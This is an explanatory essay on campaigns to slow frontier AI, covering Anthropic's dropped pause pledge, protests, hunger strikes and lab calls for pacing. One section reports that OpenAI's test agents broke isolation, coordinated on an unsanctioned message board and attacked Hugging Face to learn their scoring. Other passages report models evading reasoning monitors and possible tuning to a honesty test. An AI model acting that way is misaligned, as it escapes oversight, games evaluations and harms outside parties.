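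PauseAI UK chose Google partly because DeepMind is based in London. Its director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that other companies also worried him. At the time, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4. A letter from British politicians has less influence on a company with few ties to Britain.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a promise that bore directly on speed, whereas the Gemini letter concerned paperwork. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) dropped this commitment in a new version released on February 24, 2026.

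In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports. These could make Anthropic more transparent, but none requires it to stop.

Anthropic mainly made the familiar argument against a unilateral pause. If one developer paused while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company said it had hoped the industry would agree about the risks, but it had not. It also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

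Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason. Under the old rule, a finding that a model was dangerous could force Anthropic into a ruinous slowdown, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it was not. Karnofsky did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgments as a result. He added that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, particularly if competitors made no similar promises.

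Many outsiders nonetheless thought Anthropic had broken its word. One critic recalled that employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment and encouraged outsiders to hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already argued in 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for enormous training runs would not accept the cost.

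The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic acted in good faith, but they largely agree on why the promise failed. Gallagher concludes that it failed because it applied "to Anthropic alone", which is close to the company's own explanation. Karnofsky raises a more serious problem for the whole method. If a company decides for itself whether it has reached the danger level, its promise may be weak long before the company withdraws it.

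Criticism did not lead Anthropic to restore the commitment. According to Anthropic, it had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May, and in July the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to reverse the change. Anthropic is not known to have paused under the old rule, so there is no evidence of how its rivals would have responded to a pause.

### The comparison with cage-free eggs

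People who favor pressure on AI companies often point to the animal advocates who persuaded food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Those advocates also got public promises and then checked whether the companies kept them. Some negotiated politely, while others threatened protests and bad publicity.

The food companies have mostly kept their promises. Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of these campaigns, reported that almost 1,000 companies had gone cage-free, or 88 percent of those whose deadlines had passed. The average for the White House commitments was much lower, at 53 percent, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first counts companies that met one specific goal and the second gives partial credit for a list of vague ones. Still, the contrast suggests that AI campaigners should ask for promises with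 a date and an obvious test.

Cost is a more serious difference. Companies tend to give in when they expect resistance to cost more than compliance. Cage-free eggs might add ten or twenty percent to the price of one ingredient, so even a modest campaign can make compliance the cheaper choice. A pause would threaten a developer's main business. Intense competition gives campaigners some extra leverage, because even a small loss of staff or management time hurts more in a close race, but a pause would hurt the developer far more than those losses.

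The food companies also had a substitute: a restaurant that gives up eggs from caged hens can buy cage-free ones and serve the same breakfast. An AI developer that stops training can keep selling its existing models, but it may lose customers to a rival with a better one, and nobody sells a certified safe model of equal ability that it could offer instead.

Egg campaigners could also rely on established certification standards. When the science on chicken breeds was unsettled, they got companies to promise to use whichever breeds a certifier later approved. AI has no certifier with comparable authority, although a new organization called AVERI has begun developing ways to do independent checks.

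These differences matter much less when campaigners ask for a safety report. Writing one costs little compared with training a frontier model, and a developer can hire outside testers without giving up its product. The egg campaigns are therefore encouraging for people who want more testing and disclosure, but they offer little reason to think shaming could win a pause.

### Looking good and doing good

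Public pressure may also distort safety work. A company that wants to satisfy the public will do what looks good, and the most useful research on controlling AI is often technical and hard to explain. At the extreme, it might replace its safety researchers with compliance and publicity staff.

Some of the evidence fits this worry. After the Gender Shades audit, IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, but the follow-up test found 17 percent. IBM had counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99 percent confident. After xAI broke its own limit on how often its models lie, it released another model that scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. The score could reflect real progress or tuning to the test.

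In 2026, Google decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics feared that the team would lose access and independence. The move resembles the predicted shift from research toward public relations, but there is no sign that public pressure caused it.

The objection is weaker against requests where a company cannot easily fake compliance, such as giving outside testers a model a month before release. It is also a reason to improve the measures rather than abandon them, since few people would want companies to stop publishing safety test results because some might mislead.

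Supporters of scorecards also reply that a legislature can later turn a promise into law. Miller said after the Gemini letter that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation. A year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the British government in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough. By then, California, New York and the European Union had adopted rules that built on safety frameworks the companies had first adopted voluntarily.

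But companies can also promise less in the documents they write to comply with the law. Just before California's act took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher found the new document much thinner, with no binding safeguards attached to its levels of risk. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause soon afterward, it changed only the voluntary policy.

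## Shaming the people who work at AI companies

Some campaigners morally condemn the researchers and engineers who build frontier AI, as well as their employers. They hope talented people will leave the work, or never start it, if the people around them consider it shameful. Google gave up one military contract under pressure from its staff but continued its other work, whereas a shortage of researchers would slow all of a company's projects.

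### How moral stigma might slow a field

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, set out a detailed version of this argument in 2023. He predicted that job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence would provoke a public backlash, which could delay AGI more than strict regulation would. His argument depends on moral stigma, which is much stronger than a loss of prestige. When a career carries a moral stigma, people think it is evil, and they avoid those who do it and anyone who does business with them.

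Miller expects the stigma to cut off the supply of talent first. In his most extreme version, AI researchers lose friends, spouses and landlords. Most of them could easily leave, because they could earn a good living elsewhere in computing, for example in games or cybersecurity. He also thinks they are unusually sensitive to condemnation because they are used to being admired.

Shame could also drive away investors and business partners. Investors who already avoid tobacco, gambling and weapons might avoid AI too. If a large company such as Google owned a laboratory that the public despised, its share price might fall until it closed or sold the laboratory. Cloud providers, banks and law firms might also refuse to work with AI companies to protect their own reputations.

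Miller thinks laws and treaties depend on stigma too. Legislators find it easier to ban what the public already condemns, and he cites chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s as examples. He thinks stigma would also make a ban easier to enforce. A government can't watch every computer, but people who thought building AGI was evil would report colleagues who tried it. For the same reason, he doubts an international agreement could work unless the public in both the United States and China condemned the technology.

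### Whether the precedents fit

Critics answered that AI is far more profitable than anything on Miller's list. Chemical weapons had little commercial use. Cloning humans offered uncertain gains and required specialized skills, whereas companies in almost every industry can make money from AI. AI research is also harder to define than cloning, so the public would have trouble knowing whom to condemn. People have attacked video games and the internet on moral grounds for decades without getting either banned.

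Miller replied that the benefits of AGI are speculative, and that the public may stop believing in them. He pointed out that intelligence research and behavior genetics had also promised great benefits before moral condemnation held both fields back. But neither field offered private companies large profits within a few years, so fewer people had a reason to defend them.

Miller gives the example of cannabis, which many American states legalized as the stigma faded. But as Kuperman pointed out, federal law still forbids it despite majority support for legalization. A ban can therefore outlive the stigma behind it, even if the authorities enforce it less. The example supports Miller's claim about enforcement better than his claim about how laws get made.

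Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 tested whether public hostility deters investors. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) cites a poll in which 55 percent of American adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Anthropic also warned in its paperwork for investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still made it the largest public offering on record. Miller could fairly answer that disliking a product is very different from shunning the people who make it, but that would mean the stigma his forecast relies on had not developed, even after three years of growing public hostility.

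He also argued in 2023 that stigma in the United States would be enough at first, because it was the only significant country in the field. American officials now give competition with China as their main reason for not slowing down.

### Holly Elmore and Joe Carlsmith

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Carlsmith devised the model of safety ranges and capability frontiers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use. In a long essay about his decision, he wrote that the kind of technology Anthropic builds had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US responded on social media by calling him a sellout.

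Elmore defended the insult in an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic", she said. She was angry that people congratulated Carlsmith on his honesty after he listed the reasons not to take the job and then took it.

She was also thinking of the other employees. Carlsmith was popular among effective altruists, whose movement aims to do the most good with limited resources and has supplied many AI safety researchers. Elmore believes his arrival reassured Anthropic's staff that they had made the right choice, and that calling him a sellout weakened that reassurance. If so, public condemnation could have an effect even though Carlsmith kept the job.

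Elmore thinks Anthropic has to respond when its staff begin to doubt the company. She suspects that some of its public statements, such as those about a possible pause, are partly meant to ease these doubts. She based this on how the company words its posts and presented it as a guess.

She has also asked lab employees to imagine a future in which building superintelligence is a crime and they are on trial for attempting it. She said she wanted them to leave now, and cared about punishment only as a way to prevent the harm. She has said that she will not be friends with anyone who works for an AI lab, although she will help people who want to quit or disclose wrongdoing.

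Elmore told Shapira that she had expected her organization, PauseAI US, to spend much of its time protesting against companies, but that it now concentrates on putting voters in touch with their representatives. She moved from San Francisco to Washington for this reason.

### The case for leaving insiders alone

The people most easily shamed out of a job at an AI company are probably those who already worry about the risks. If they leave, their replacements may worry less. Losing them may not slow the company either, particularly if the people who quit are safety researchers and the engineers who train new models stay. Elmore disputes this distinction because she thinks technical safety research is more likely to help companies build powerful AI than to make it safe.

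Condemnation may also harden those who remain. Miller himself says that the researchers who stayed in stigmatized sciences such as behavior genetics were disagreeable, self-sufficient people who had learned to ignore attacks. An AI industry left with only such people would be smaller, but its staff would be very difficult to persuade.

Campaigners also need information and allies. Employees who expect contempt have less reason to tell outsiders what a company is doing, and an offer to help whistleblowers may not overcome that reluctance. When Elmore cut ties with the effective altruism movement, one member replied that he had donated $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her writing, and that she was wrong to dismiss people like him.

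If Elmore is right about morale at Anthropic, employees with doubts have a reason to stay. A company that makes concessions to keep worried employees would have less reason to make them once those employees had left. Far more Google employees signed the letter against Project Maven than resigned over it, so most of the objectors were still there to put pressure on the company.

Shapira proposed a compromise in which people Anthropic wanted to hire would set conditions together, as a union would. They might insist on the right to say publicly that they work at Anthropic and that somebody should stop it. This would use the shortage of talented researchers as leverage without asking anyone to give up the career. But it would require a lot of coordination among people competing for the same jobs.

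Elmore replies that insiders have had years to slow the race and have not done so. Her example is Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who, she says, was closely involved in writing the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy. He had argued to her that such conditional commitments were the best approach. Anthropic later dropped its commitment to pause, and Hubinger stayed. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without employees like him, and they may have prevented worse decisions. But their most important achievement toward slowing the race was the pause commitment, which is no longer in force.

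### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was 27 and had spent three years at the two companies. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large amount of data, so his departure took a researcher away from building more capable models. He said he was leaving the industry.

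Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers who could see the danger carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. The developers in the two-player game reason the same way. An employee who quits gives up a well-paid job, and the work continues without them.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

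Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Neither company immediately commented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the resignation that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

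The episode is good evidence that some people inside the companies share the campaigners' fears and will say so under their own names, but it offers little evidence that shame works. Coxon said he left because of the companies' conduct, and did not mention being ashamed in front of friends or strangers. Hubinger agreed with his criticism and kept his job, so people who accept that the danger is real do not necessarily quit.

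One resignation also cannot show whether AI companies are finding it harder to recruit. To find out, researchers would need to know how many candidates turn down offers on moral grounds, how many employees leave for the same reason, and whether either number rises after public condemnation. They would also need to know where those who leave go, since a researcher who moves from one frontier developer to another has not slowed the field.

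So far, Coxon has mainly affected the public debate. A warning from someone who gave up a career at Anthropic is harder to dismiss as marketing than one from its chief executive. This could help campaigners who want laws, even if Anthropic replaced him within weeks.

### Hunger strikes, an occupation and blockades

Other campaigners have taken greater personal risks to embarrass the companies. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, who had helped found the protest group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand that it stop developing ever more powerful AI. He fasted for 30 days, taking vitamins and electrolytes. Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind in London at the same time, but demanded only that its head, Demis Hassabis, say that DeepMind would stop if the other major developers did.

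Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. A colleague reportedly passed his letter on to Hassabis. Several publications covered the strikes, but neither company responded, according to UnHerd (2026).

The next year's protests led to more arrests. On August 10, 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. They stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). QuitGPT organized the occupation with the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. They wanted politicians to "Dump Big Tech", and one organizer spoke about jobs, drinking water and money in elections. OpenAI could address all these concerns without delaying the training of its next model.

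Protesters also faced heavier penalties. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old from San Francisco, was due to begin a 14-day jail sentence in August over an earlier protest. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) described her as the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported that Coxon was among them. Many called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. This demand concerns speed, because a company that automates its research could advance much faster. Anthropic says on its website that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready.

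Police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. The officer in charge said police planned to release them with a ticket and a court date (Pho (2026), *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Police also arrested at least four people that day for blocking an entrance at the Nasdaq site in New York, but the listing went ahead. The New York protesters belonged to a different campaign, which objected to Anthropic's military work and to the risk that pension funds would lose money on its shares.

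Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters. Callender set eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, lists several demands:

- Anthropic should stop work on recursive self-improvement.
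- It should stop training and developing AI.
- It should spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
- It should add a message headed "AI might kill everyone" to all its products.

The message would be easy for Anthropic to produce and would not slow its research, whereas the other three demands would transform the company. Callender was counting on bad publicity, and says in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) that a fast of more than 40 days would look bad for Anthropic. OpenAI might be the next target. A second person joined on the second day, and several others sat with Callender at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment. Callender was still fasting on December 2, the tenth day of the strike.

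Many people who share the hunger strikers' fears dislike the tactic. When Reichstadter fasted in 2025, some of them argued that he was risking his health mainly to impress people who already agreed with him, and that others might copy him. Someone else replied that critics were too quick to call hunger strikes useless. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between AI safety advocates' claims about how urgent the danger is and their willingness to take drastic measures.

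Krištopaitytė reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was building a system to monitor anti-AI activism (*Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*).

### Violence in 2026

In April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texas man with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device. According to a federal complaint, he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction". He pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers said he had been in an acute mental health crisis and had not meant to harm anyone. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary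 hearing.

Also in April, an unknown attacker fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers". The note suggests a local dispute over construction and gives no sign that the attacker was worried about superintelligence.

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's home and said the suspect had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI said he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted roughly 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but one had been flagged as ambiguous, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

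Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, called the attacks on Altman's home horrifying. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community, but that the community should think about how to keep people from turning to extremism. Miller ruled out violence because campaigners would lose their moral advantage by using it. But people who promote moral stigma by describing researchers as evil cannot control whether their message reaches someone willing to use violence.

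### Whether extreme tactics help moderate groups

Sociologists call the more extreme wing of a movement its radical flank. It may help moderate groups by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by discrediting the whole cause.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in 2022 with two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, and the experimenters varied how radical the second group was. People supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

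Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory by surveying people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organization. This design is more realistic than an experiment but gives weaker evidence of cause and effect. The researchers could not control who heard about the protests, and other events that week may have changed people's views.

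Both studies measured what people said about moderate groups, not whether a company or government changed its conduct. They also concerned causes the public already knew well. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, nonetheless said that AI campaigners could learn from the climate movement's variety of tactics. Some climate groups try to change how the public thinks, while others press for specific changes.

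PauseAI could benefit in this way from Stop AI's blockades, since it lobbies lawmakers for many of the same things. But this works only if people can tell the two groups apart, and their names are easily confused. After the attack on Altman's home, both groups had to answer questions about a man neither considered a member.

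## Marches for a conditional pause, and the companies' own call for one

Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, later organized Stop the AI Race, a series of marches on AI companies' offices in San Francisco. The marchers want every company to promise a conditional pause. By September 2026, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed slower development. The campaigners credit public pressure for these endorsements, while the companies cite what AI models had started to do.

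### The promise the marchers want

Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, quotes the demand as of July that the chief executive of every major AI lab "must publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" on condition that "every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". Stop The AI Race (2026) said in its invitation to an earlier march that independent auditors would check compliance. People could keep using existing models, and Sloan thinks businesses and researchers could spend decades working out what to do with them.

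Companies usually answer calls to stop by saying that pausing alone is futile because their rivals would carry on. Anthropic gave this reason when it dropped its own commitment to pause. The objection doesn't apply to a conditional promise, because a company that makes one can keep training until its rivals agree to stop, so it never ends up with the payoff of 0 in the game between two developers. The company gives up very little unless everyone else joins. A chief executive who claims to want a joint slowdown therefore needs another reason not to sign.

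If each company promises to stop only after its rivals have stopped, they all keep going. A commenter on *you should come to the ai protest*, an appeal to join the July march, suggested that each lab instead promise to stop once every major lab had made the same promise. The pause would then begin when the last lab signed, so no lab would have to stop before the others.

### What the promise leaves open

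How hard the condition is to meet depends on which labs count as "major". If many do, one reckless company can keep all the others racing, even if it is well behind them, but if only a few do, the companies left out can catch up during the pause. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026), the organizer asked companies to stop if "every other major AI company (and China)" did the same. Promises from American executives alone could not satisfy that condition, which would probably require the Chinese government's involvement.

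It is also unclear what the companies would have to stop doing, because the organizers sometimes refer to frontier development in general and sometimes to new or more powerful models. A company that stopped training new models could still improve an old one or use it for AI research. It might then be ready to train a much stronger model as soon as the pause ended. The demand also includes no end date or conditions for starting again.

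Auditors would need access to each company's computers and staff, and those in China could not get it without the government's permission.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel even if their motive is safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety with each other. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the European Union (EU) has no equivalent. The EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and has since created comparable protection only for sustainability standards agreed between competitors. Separate public promises might carry less legal risk than a private deal, but each company's promise would still depend on what its competitors do.

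*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an older proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the research organization GovAI, addresses some of these gaps. It suggests that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the others, once notified, would pause related work. They would resume only after studying the danger, taking precautions and meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run the scheme, relying on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. They too saw competition law as a serious obstacle.

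Their scheme gives companies a reason to stop and a way to start again, which the marchers' one-sentence demand does not. But it lets all the companies keep racing until a model fails a test, so it depends on tests that catch the danger in time. The marchers want a pause as soon as all the companies agree to one, regardless of test results.

### From Davos to San Francisco

The campaign's first target was Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom Trazzi asked for such a promise during his fast. The organizers say Hassabis told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he was open to the idea, but that international coordination was one of the main bottlenecks. They called this a first step, but Hassabis had not made the promise, which they wanted in order to help solve that coordination problem.

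According to Stop The AI Race, Amodei said at the same meeting that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones involved. Elsewhere he has argued that Anthropic can't slow down because geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace.

The first San Francisco march took place on March 21, a few weeks after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Trazzi cited that reversal as part of the background to the march. Protesters walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI. Trazzi had expected about 140 people and thought the march would be the largest American protest about AI safety so far. Dada put the turnout at nearly 200.

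On July 11 the marchers went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trazzi had expected about 200 people from 13 groups. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) doesn't give an exact count, but Sloan put the crowd in the "low hundreds". Trazzi, repeating someone else's description, said half the participants were AI safety people and half were members of other groups, such as opponents of data centers.

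The narrow demand seems to have helped with recruitment. Sloan would not have joined a march against AI in general, and liked that the companies could conceivably meet this one's demand. *you should come to the ai protest* also invites the companies' employees, arguing that they would not be opposing their employers, who had endorsed a conditional pause in principle but "stopped short of committing".

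Later protests made other demands. In September, Trazzi complained that the U.S. government had not answered the companies' calls for intervention, and urged San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. About two dozen people attended the September 17 rally, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). A city's pause would be unusually easy to avoid, since a company could move the work to an office across the bay.

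On October 20, Stop the AI Race was one of 18 partner organizations, including the Women's March and National Nurses United, in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Their slogan, "Freeze AI Now", did not make the freeze conditional on what rivals did. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that the protesters also wanted Congress to regulate AI. A larger coalition can bring out more people, but the campaign risks losing the precise request that made it hard for companies to dismiss.

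### What the companies and their staff asked for

Anthropic came closest to the marchers' demand on June 4, 2026, when its in-house research institute published *When AI Builds Itself*, which discusses recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It promised to help build systems that would let developers confirm that others had stopped. If such systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

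Sloan thought this passage was similar in spirit to the marchers' demand. Trazzi pointed out that a company that "expects" to do something hasn't committed to doing it. Anthropic's prediction also applied only once the means of verification existed, and nobody had a deadline for building them.

On July 28, employees of several leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it within about a day. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). Of the first 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, and about a quarter of the total did not give their names publicly.

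The signers asked the U.S. government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, in case that ever became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they wanted an international framework. The signers addressed Washington instead of their own employers and did not ask for a slowdown at that time, so they could sign and keep training new models without contradiction.

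Pachocki went further in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published on September 6. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". (Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards.) He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could then enforce those standards, and developers would have to meet them before continuing.

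Pachocki's reasons were mainly technical. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, and he reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He also expected AI systems to take over more of their own development within a few years.

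Pachocki said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he didn't say what would make it necessary. He made no promise to stop if others did. OpenAI was still directing its research toward recursive self-improvement, which he considered the only way to stay at the frontier. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI also reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human staff worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

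Six days later, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

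Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", which separates his plan from the marchers' pause. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had. He also argued that the pause some people demanded in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He thought that by 2026, however, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

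Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. OpenAI also promised to give evaluators similar access. Berkowitz (2026) wondered in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

In the same month, New York legislators wrote to the labs asking for a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. Companies would have to accept it jointly, so the request was closer to the marchers' demand than Pachocki's essay was. But the letter wasn't binding, and a pacing framework could slow development without ever pausing it.

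### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

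Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was small. But Amodei worried that a more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe by behaving the same way. He thought such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wrote that other companies, including Anthropic, had experienced similar but less serious incidents.

Axios reported that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, but did not give the length or extent of the pause. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the company also said in August it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. The two reports may describe the same decision. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than five weeks after the August announcement, so the slowdown probably did not delay the model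 for long.

Still, OpenAI restricted some of its frontier work without first getting a promise from any rival, which shows that a single company can halt work at least briefly when it has a strong enough reason. A company whose agents have just attacked another business also has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting its own computers. Those reasons weaken once it believes it has fixed the problem, and a longer pause for everyone's benefit would be much harder to sustain.

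### What changed the companies' position

After describing Hassabis's answer, Stop The AI Race wrote in its March invitation, "Public pressure works". The timing fits that claim, since the protesters made their request in September and he responded in January. They may have helped prompt interviewers to ask the question. However, Amodei expressed a similar willingness to coordinate at Davos, although the hunger striker outside his company had demanded that it stop unconditionally. Executives may simply have found a joint pause easy to support when it seemed unlikely to happen.

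The break-in happened in July, so it could not have prompted Anthropic's June post. The March protest may have, since the post resembled the marchers' demand and Anthropic had recently been criticized for abandoning its commitment to pause. But researchers had been discussing coordinated pauses since at least 2023, and Anthropic had another reason to raise the subject because it was writing about the growing role of AI in its own research.

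Later statements support the other explanation more strongly. Amodei said he was convinced by how much faster AI had been advancing since about the summer and by agents' attack on Hugging Face. Pachocki cited OpenAI's internal results and its difficulty monitoring new models. The attack also changed the minds of people with no product to sell. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), the blogger Mowshowitz wrote that until the attack he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down at that point.

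Executives have little reason to credit protesters, so their stated motives can't settle whether the marches influenced them. Which companies moved, and when, provides some evidence. The marchers visited xAI in March, but Musk pointedly stayed out of industry calls for a slowdown until September 12, when he endorsed Amodei's essay about an hour after its publication. Neither of the two marches stopped at Meta, yet its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier". Both cases suggest that new evidence and the example of other AI leaders mattered more than a protest outside the office.

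Broader public pressure probably contributed. Berkowitz noted that the chief executives spoke up 51 days before the midterm elections. Data centers were unpopular, and lawmakers had realized they could win support by cracking down on AI. Endorsing a slower pace may have been the industry's best chance of avoiding rules it disliked. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic four days earlier had also made many more people aware of the danger. The break-in and the new models caused part of this alarm, so the two explanations overlap. A few hundred marchers could have added to the alarm, but there is little evidence that they were decisive.

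### Whether the companies meant it

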